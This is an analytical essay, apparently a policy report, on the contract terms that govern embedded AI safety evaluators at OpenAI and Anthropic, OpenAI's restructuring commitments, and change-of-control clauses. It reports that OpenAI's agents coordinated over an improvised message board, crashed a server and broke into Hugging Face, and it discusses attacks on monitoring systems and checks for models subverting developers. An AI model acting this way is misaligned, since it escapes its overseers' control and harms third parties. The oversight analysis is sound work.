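Six people working full-time for four months would put in roughly 520 working days. OpenAI allowed far less time for an outside investigation earlier in the year, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days in total. They had access to the records but too little time to read them, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt,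 wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

### Publication and redaction

Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

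Apollo's agreement gives OpenAI more room to request redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Apollo said that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

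A rule about OpenAI's motive is hard to enforce. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so a company that dislikes a finding will often have a genuine commercial reason to withhold the evidence for it. Apollo would have to show that this reason was a pretext. With a list of categories fixed in advance, an evaluator only has to compare the deleted passage with the list. The protection this gives METR depends on how broad Anthropic's categories are, and CNA's account of the announcement does not list them.

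Apollo also agreed not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it, or if Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records. But Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods, so it might not be able to see the records for that week. Without those records or OpenAI's confirmation, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something an employee had said.

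The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and an evaluator that published hearsay would lose credibility. The company's confirmation is also stronger evidence than an anonymous remark. But the rule lets OpenAI decide first on any damaging fact that Apollo cannot document, and no deadline for that decision is public. A firmer version would treat silence after, say, ten working days as a refusal, so that OpenAI could not delay a report by not answering.

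### Money and independence

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need a developer's money to pay its staff. AI companies do give it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

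That support makes METR's independence less complete than its accounts suggest. Anthropic says that an evaluator should have no shares in the company it assesses and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has no ordinary financial dependence, but it studies the newest models and cannot easily do without access to them. A developer could put pressure on METR by cutting off free tokens for its other projects, even if the embedded team kept its access. Anthropic does separate the embedded work from those projects in one respect, since METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

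Less is known about the finances of OpenAI's pilot. The company does not appear to have said whether it pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying the firm. Help with debugging may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge that run for the public.

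RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that more than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies. Developers still choose their own evaluators, and one known for harsh reports may not be invited back. A long agreement would reduce the pressure to soften reports, because the evaluator would not need a new invitation after each one. Outside funding would not reduce this pressure, because METR's donors cannot give it access to an unreleased model.

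### What happened under earlier terms

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how this dependence affected a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The published report includes four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left.

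Each company also decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR said it made such choices, including the silent exit, partly because it needed good working relationships.

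The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication for notice only, and called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But when it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Evaluators may therefore have to negotiate editorial freedom in each new agreement.

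OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face breach and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Reuters investigation. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. Changes of emphasis are harder to detect than a blacked-out paragraph, and a contract that regulates only redactions would not cover them.

The record also includes criticism that developers did not suppress. A review by METR (2026), published in May, found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's October summary.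 Redactions have not always been contentious. METR (2025) checked those Anthropic made to an earlier report and found them justified on balance.

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 had a less satisfactory outcome. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave them data on training and computing power, shared results from unreleased models, and let them interview employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

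Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. According to a German translation of METR's statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

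Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

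McCandlish's argument is plausible, and METR's report did contain conclusions that were awkward for the company, including that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Verifying that requires the evidence that Anthropic removed. A contract could let a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, read the full version and report whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Competitors would learn nothing new, and the public would no longer depend on a single organisation's judgement.

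McCandlish also said that the assessment began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. The heavy redactions therefore do not show how Anthropic will behave under its October agreement, which replaces a general right to redact with preset categories. If one of those categories covers information that could help competitors move faster, Anthropic could redact much the same evidence again.

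### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

OpenAI links its four agreements to the White House Accord and presents them as the first phase of a longer programme. According to IT Pro, OpenAI says that assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, and that further embedded work will follow. OpenAI believes the arrangement gives outsiders the evidence and context to find failures that the company did not anticipate.

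Critics compare the pilot with what Altman promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that the assessors lack the promised "employee-like access". It objects that OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to, approves in advance what Transluce can use, and gives each organisation different terms. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI calls METR's assessment "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

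Mowshowitz is more favourable to the pilot but agrees that it does not meet the pledge. He thinks the four evaluators are good choices and their investigations valuable, and he notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the Accord. He is worried because OpenAI cited the Accord rather than Altman's stronger pledge, which looks to him like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

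Altman had promised to match Anthropic, so Anthropic's agreement with METR is a fair standard for judging Apollo's access at OpenAI, which falls short of it. An ordinary OpenAI researcher can talk to colleagues without the company choosing which ones. Some of the objections are weaker. Different terms for each assessor make sense if one is studying a training run and another release decisions, and METR could produce important findings because it is free to set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

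Altman does not appear to have set a date for employee-level access, which makes it harder to say that OpenAI has broken the pledge. The company can describe any narrower arrangement as a step towards that access. Its 2023 promise of computing power had the same weakness. If Altman had promised employee-level access for at least one evaluator by 31 December 2026, outsiders could have judged the November agreements against that promise.

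### What a sufficient access clause would specify

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the word. They argue that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, and they propose a common taxonomy so that developers and evaluators can specify what access they mean. It is useful for contracts to address model access, information and time separately, because a generous amount of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had a great deal of information but only six days.

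A second framework from January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, starts from the purpose of an audit. It was published by AVERI, an organisation led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, with 47 co-authors. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access. A contract could use these levels to state how much confidence an audit should provide. If the evaluator could not reach the agreed level with the access it received, it would have grounds to say that the developer had not met its obligations.

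The clause should name the model versions that the evaluator can test. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version that METR calls "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. Those terms would be a reasonable minimum for testing a finished model. An embedded evaluator also needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In September, Apollo argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

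METR's proposals of October 2026 deal mostly with information. Mother Jones reported that, ideally, evaluators would be able to use the same code and infrastructure as staff doing similar research, including training code and simulation environments. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of access limits and redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement the next day, and the terms cover much of this list. Apollo's terms at OpenAI conflict with the request for private interviews, at least where OpenAI picks the participants and handles follow-up questions.

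Over the years, an evaluator's access is more likely to keep covering a developer's new models and tools if the clause lists what the evaluator cannot see rather than what it can. Apollo can see material relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods, so it may have to negotiate again if OpenAI trains a new model or replaces its monitoring system. METR can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, apart from the listed exclusions, so its access would normally cover a new internal tool without an amendment.

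Anthropic's approach has its own weakness, because the benchmark, its internal risk assessment teams' access, can change. If the company restricted those teams' access, for example after a leak, METR's would shrink too, and Anthropic could still claim to treat both alike. A careful clause would set a minimum, for example by giving the evaluator the same access as a named internal team, and never less than that team had on the date of signing.

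Besides a total number of months, the clause should set a minimum period with each new model before launch and a deadline for the developer to answer requests for data. Suppose Apollo makes 40 requests during its four months at OpenAI, each request depends on the previous answer, and each answer takes three working days. Apollo would need 120 working days just for the answers, but the whole assignment has only about 87. With a one-day limit, it would wait 40 days and have more than half the assignment left for analysis. In practice evaluators can work on several questions at once, but slow answers would still hurt Apollo more than OpenAI.

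### Term, renewal and withdrawal

The published terms at both companies give evaluators no minimum duration, right to renew or remedy if the developer withdraws. The contracts are not public and may contain notice periods or termination clauses. Apollo's assignment is planned to last four months, and OpenAI has not said whether it could end the work sooner. Transluce's 2027 study and METR's second assessment were still plans when OpenAI announced them. METR's agreement with Anthropic has no reported end date, which could mean it will continue indefinitely or Anthropic can end it at any time.

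In the earlier formula for when a developer gains from breach, L therefore appears to be zero. Only damage to its reputation would deter a developer from withdrawing, and that depends on people finding out. METR's pilot removed even this deterrent, because a company could exit silently, without anyone outside knowing it had taken part. Anthropic would find it harder to hide the end of its current arrangement, because it has announced that six METR employees work in its offices. Its agreement also lets METR publish findings about company practices, and these might include a decision to remove the evaluators.

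A contract could state this right expressly, allowing the evaluator to announce that the developer had ended the arrangement early or cut the agreed access, when it did so, and the reason it gave. The clause would not burden a developer that kept its promise. Because it sets no sum of money for a breach, a court would have little reason to refuse to enforce it under the rule against excessive penalties. The contract could also require several months' notice so that the evaluator could finish its report while it still had access.

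Publicity would work less well against a gradual reduction in access. A developer could answer requests more slowly, offer fewer staff for interview or move important work to a system outside the agreement, and each change might seem too minor to publicize. METR's experience in the pilot suggests that an evaluator that values the relationship might let several such changes pass. A contract could address this by requiring a short quarterly report of the number of requests made, granted and refused, and the average time to answer. The evaluator would then not have to decide whether each refusal was serious enough to justify a public complaint.

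Apollo also wants lasting access. On 1 October it published a post on the "persistent, deep access" that embedded evaluators need to check a developer's safety claims. Six weeks later it announced a four-month pilot with OpenAI and called it an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Apollo will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Its finding on that claim will apply to the models and periods that the two sides agreed on. OpenAI will go on training and using new models after the six researchers leave, and no published term entitles Apollo to examine those models.

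## OpenAI's restructuring agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit parent agreed with California to keep an internal safety committee that can stop the release of a model. The agreement has no end date, and California can take a dispute over it to court. This commitment is more durable than the access of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, who have no published right to stay. Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments as California.

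OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It launched a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to fund that mission. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a for-profit public benefit corporation. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have run charitable projects without controlling the business.

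State attorneys general supervise charities and can set conditions when one restructures, as they do when nonprofit hospitals change ownership. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California each reviewed OpenAI's plan for more than a year. OpenAI revised the plan to leave the nonprofit in control, and both officials then agreed not to object. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion.

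### The duties and who can check them

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets only the Foundation appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Four other duties concern the Foundation's capacity to oversee the company.

| Duty | Terms | Deadline | Who can check | What California can do on breach |
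|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to halt releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models" | None; the power continues | The attorney general, who gets the contract behind the power and advance notice of material changes | Ask a court to restore the power, or act against the Foundation's directors under charity law |
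| Staff and resources | The company provides, free of charge, what the Foundation "reasonably requires" for its mission | None; the duty continues until the Foundation agrees in writing to end it | The Foundation's board; the attorney general can ask at regular meetings | Ask a court to make the Foundation secure what it needs |
| Second separate director | At least one Foundation director besides the committee's chair serves only on the Foundation's board | 28 October 2026 | Anyone who compares the two boards | Ask a court to order the change |
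| Public reports | The company reports on its progress toward the mission | At least once a year, with no date for the first report | Anyone | Ask a court to order publication |

The committee can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

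A separate contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which actions need approval, or whether an internal test of an unreleased model does.

The duty to provide resources is strong in that the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the Foundation and the company disagree. But the memorandum sets no minimum number of staff, so the company owes the committee nothing extra until the Foundation asks for it.

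Bonta's office can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. OpenAI must give the office "timely information" about its operations. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the Foundation's own rights. Bonta can hire experts to review such a proposal at the Foundation's expense.

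Delaware's commitments closely match these, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Its summary also mentions advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

### How far the documents bind

California's agreement is called a memorandum, like the federal testing agreements of 2024, but it reads much more like a contract. Its list of commitments follows the words "It is therefore agreed", and in return the attorney general "shall not object" to the conversion. The parties accept the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

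OpenAI could argue that some of the commitments are too loose to enforce. The document calls them "Representations", and the promise to keep both headquarters in California is subject to the directors' legal duties. This argument would be stronger against the promise to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers than against the one-year deadline for a second director.

The memorandum sets no payment for a breach, so under the contract itself L is zero in the earlier formula. California would instead ask a court to order OpenAI to perform. Some orders would be simple, because a judge can easily tell whether a company has published a report. But an order to staff a committee adequately would require continuing supervision, which made the House of Lords reluctant to order a supermarket to stay open. California law also makes the attorney general responsible for seeing that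 charities carry out their purposes, an advantage that a commercial landlord lacks.

Only the Foundation signed the memorandum, which is dated 27 October 2025. The company did not exist in its new form until it filed its charter the next day. Several of the promises are nonetheless about the company's actions, such as publishing reports. If the company failed to publish one, California's clearest contract claim would be against the Foundation, which would have to use its control or its own contracts to make the company comply. The rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety issues is more secure, because it is in the company's charter and binds its directors directly.

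Delaware's document is less obviously a contract because it is a Statement of No Objection, a decision by one official, Attorney General Jennings. She made the commitments a condition of that decision. She also represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She could sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting those beneficiaries even if the statement is not a contract.

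Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) interprets these powers broadly. The group, a coalition of lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee, had campaigned against the original plan. It argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. To prove a commercial motive, an attorney general would need to know why the committee acted as it did. The coalition therefore wants the states to require the committee to record its reasons in writing when it makes each important decision. The memorandum does not require this.

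Both states had more bargaining power in 2025, before the conversion, when they could threaten to hold up a deal that OpenAI badly wanted. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given his office all the material facts, so he could reopen the matter if it had not. But investors have since bought shares on the basis of the new structure, and a court would probably hesitate to undo it over a missed report.

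### The committee's use of its powers

Kolter testified about the committee's work in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Many other times, he said, it had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is some evidence against the view of Public Citizen's Robert Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter did not name the models in the testimony the coalition quotes, and both requests may date from before the restructuring. The absence of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much. A delay of a few days would be a much weaker test than a refusal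 to release a model the company's revenue depended on.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reassessed the agreements in early September and counted Kolter's testimony in OpenAI's favour. Its main concern was staffing, because the committee consists of part-time directors and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

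Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, not committee staff, so his answer is inconclusive. The company may also be lending employees to the committee under its unpublished services agreement with the Foundation. The coalition therefore rated this duty only "potentially noncompliant".

The memorandum requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, but it does not mention staff for the Foundation's safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the deal, wrongly claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. If the Foundation's board decided that its part-time directors needed no help, the company could provide none and still comply. California would then have to argue that the directors had neglected their duty to the mission, which is harder to prove than a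 failure to fill an agreed number of posts.

### Questions after the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed that much can go wrong before there is a release for the committee to halt. OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face took place the following weekend.

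The committee's duties cover "model development and deployment", so it had authority to oversee the company's testing practices. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Kolter is entitled to safety information that the company shares with its board, but this would not help him if employees never told the board about the warnings. Requiring the company to report serious incidents to the committee within, for example, 48 hours would close this gap. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the breach.

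The coalition also rated the mission-only rule "potentially noncompliant" because of the breach and other incidents. The evidence for this is thin, because the rule governs what directors may consider, and a company can fail to notice rogue agents through poor monitoring without any director having put profit first. A stronger point is that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, since April 2025, and the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. Employees who followed the framework would not have learned of this power from it. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

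OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the coalition's report point by point. It also did not respond when CalMatters asked about safeguards for the Foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri later defended its response to the breach, telling the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

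### The one-year deadlines and the lawsuit

OpenAI met the deadline for a second separate director seven weeks early. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who does not sit on the company's board. California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but even the critics' report card counts his appointment as meeting the requirement. Delaware's summary is clearer because it requires only that two Foundation directors not be on the company's board.

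The appointment barely changed the board's balance. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, including two whom OpenAI added in July. These nine must enforce the Foundation's rights against a company they also run. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, but training cannot remove the conflict of interest. The memorandum also sets no deadline for replacing Christiano or Kolter if either leaves.

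The deadline for the first public report is less certain because the memorandum says only "at least annually". OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, and the coalition expected it soon because the conversion had closed in late October 2025. It is unclear whether OpenAI published one by the anniversary of the conversion. The company could argue that a report in December 2026 would still be on time. It could also satisfy the wording with a few pages about its products. The coalition wants the report to cover the committee's interventions, budget and staff, but the memorandum doesn't require any of these.

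Bonta's action against OpenAI that autumn was over the breach. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators, he sued the Foundation and the company.

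The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance as legal grounds on its first page, and neither depends on a breach of the memorandum. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

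The choice to sue under the two general laws is understandable because they apply to the conduct that caused the harm and let Bonta sue the company directly, and one of them allows civil penalties. The memorandum provides no monetary remedy and contains little about how to test a model. California has shown that it is willing to take OpenAI to court, but not that it would do so over a breach of the memorandum such as a missing report or an understaffed committee.

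The complaint also raises doubts about how well the memorandum keeps the attorney general informed. OpenAI had been required to keep Bonta's office informed since October 2025, yet he resorted to subpoenas. He alleges that even these produced little beyond public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively. If Bonta's account is right, regular meetings and a promise of "timely information" are a poor substitute for requiring the company to hand over specified records by a set date.

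Jennings warned in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but she does not appear to have sued OpenAI over the restructuring commitments.

### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI filed paperwork for a listing in June 2026 and now plans to go public in 2027, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A listing would not by itself end the memorandum or the committee's approval right. The memorandum stays in force until both parties agree to end it, and the company's contract with the Foundation would still bind it after new investors bought its shares.

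The Foundation's control over the company depends on a special class of shares, Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, the company needs its written approval to change the company's mission, sell most of the business or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry a vote on directors. But the memorandum does not prevent the Foundation's board from giving up the Class N shares. If the board did so to make the company more attractive to investors, California's guarantees of nonprofit control would lapse by their own terms.

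California would probably get 21 days' notice of such a step because it looks like a change of control, though the memorandum does not define that term. The notice would not let Attorney General Bonta veto the step, but it would give him three weeks to persuade a court that the directors were about to violate the mission. An ordinary stock market listing that left the Class N rights intact might not require this notice.

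The committee's approval right has a different weakness. It rests on a contract between two parties with mostly the same directors, so the people who would propose weakening it before a listing could also accept the change for the Foundation. The Foundation must notify Bonta before making material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days ahead. Removing the approval right would breach the memorandum, but narrowing the list of actions that need approval would be harder to challenge, particularly while the list is secret.

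New shareholders could also put pressure on the company's board. Under the company's charter, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares must support it. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, that figure would fall to about 83%. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. Shareholders cannot remove members of the safety committee from the Foundation's board.

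A change in corporate structure could cause more trouble, because the memorandum does not expressly bind a successor to the company. If OpenAI placed a new parent company above the existing one and listed the parent's shares instead, California would want the parent to accept the same duties in writing. The Foundation's approval rights over mergers and changes of control would let it insist on this, but the memorandum does not oblige it to.

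The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its 26% stake was worth $130 billion at the conversion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company, so the target is roughly $5 trillion before any adjustment for new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this incentive could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. Although the money would go to a charity, a committee that halted a lucrative model could cost its own organisation a large sum.

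However, a stock market listing could make the committee's powers easier to check. US securities rules generally require a company going public to disclose its material contracts, and this contract might qualify because investors would want to know when a committee outside the company can block a product. If OpenAI filed it with its prospectus, the public could read which decisions need the committee's approval.

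## Access after a sale or a dispute: Cursor, Hugging Face and the Pentagon

A stock market listing would leave OpenAI's contracts in force, but the outright sale of a company can end its contracts if the other party has negotiated a right to leave when the owner changes. OpenAI had that right in its contract to supply models to Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, and used it two weeks after SpaceX finished buying Cursor.

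### The Cursor cutoff

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI developer xAI in February 2026. In June it agreed to buy Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. The sale closed on 14 August, and on 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited period after a change of control. The company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of a breach, and did not need to, because the change of control was enough to allow cancellation. If the contract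 had allowed termination only for breach, OpenAI would have had to wait for one and then prove it.

Cursor got 76 days' notice, which OpenAI described as the maximum under the contract. The shutoff date was exactly 90 days after the sale closed. This would fit a clause requiring any cancellation to take effect within 90 days of a change of control, although the contract is not public and the match may be a coincidence. Under such a clause, every day OpenAI spent deciding would have shortened Cursor's notice. A fixed notice period that starts on the day the other side is told is safer.

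The notice covered only the models Cursor already had. OpenAI said it would supply no future ones, which ruled out Astra, its forthcoming flagship. An evaluator on the same terms would spend its last months testing models the developer was about to replace, so a notice clause for evaluators should also cover any model the developer finishes before access ends.

Cursor's users could have partly worked around the cutoff by connecting the editor to their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). An evaluator could likewise use an ordinary account to reach a developer's public models, but not its unreleased ones.

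OpenAI ultimately let Cursor keep its access. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, says the agreement also strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms or described the new rules in detail.

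OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it data centre capacity. The right to cancel put OpenAI in a strong position to renegotiate, and OpenAI says it obtained better safeguards.

No safety research depended on the Cursor contract. But the same clause could do real damage in an agreement between a developer and an evaluator if it let the developer cancel when either of them changed owners. A buyer that disliked outside testing could end it within three months of taking over, or threaten to do so until the evaluator accepted narrower access. If the developer is sold, the new owner should have to continue the agreement unless the evaluator or its funder chooses to end it. Regulators can sometimes impose such a duty on the buyer directly, as they did when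 Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel.

### When somebody buys the evaluator

An evaluator can also be sold. Anthropic was discussing an evaluator role with Hugging Face while Nvidia, the chip designer, was acquiring it. Large AI developers buy Nvidia's chips, so Hugging Face could end up writing critical reports about its parent's customers. It is unclear whether Anthropic's rule on evaluators' financial independence extends to an evaluator's parent. If it does not, an evaluator could comply even if its parent had a large stake in the result.

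The conflict would have been clearer if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, the interpretability company that now helps monitor OpenAI's training runs. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Outsiders could not have treated Goodfire's findings as independent if OpenAI had owned it, even though its researchers might well have done the same work with better access. A contract between the two companies would have been little help, since OpenAI would have controlled both sides.

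A change-of-control clause on the evaluator's side could deal with such sales, but it has to define a change of control. Buying more than half of the votes is an obvious trigger, though a much smaller stake could compromise an evaluator if the buyer is an AI developer or one of its main suppliers. The parties might therefore set the threshold at 10% for AI developers and their main suppliers, and 50% for other buyers.

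The simplest option would be to let the developer cancel the contract if the evaluator is sold. Developers have a legitimate reason to want this, because a rival could buy the evaluator and learn what its staff know about the developer's unreleased models. But cancelling would leave the developer without an evaluator, which it might prefer.

A better clause would still require the developer to admit an evaluator after the current one's role ended. Access would pass to a replacement from a list both sides had agreed on at signing. The outgoing team would stay until the replacement started, hand over its notes under the same confidentiality rules, and publish any report it had nearly finished. If the clause allowed 76 days, as in Cursor's case, and the developer took 60 days to vet the new team, the two teams would overlap for 16 days. If vetting took 90 days, no evaluator would have access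 for 14 days.

The clause also needs someone to enforce it when the developer is the buyer. A funder or a public body could sign the contract as a third party, with its own right to demand a replacement.

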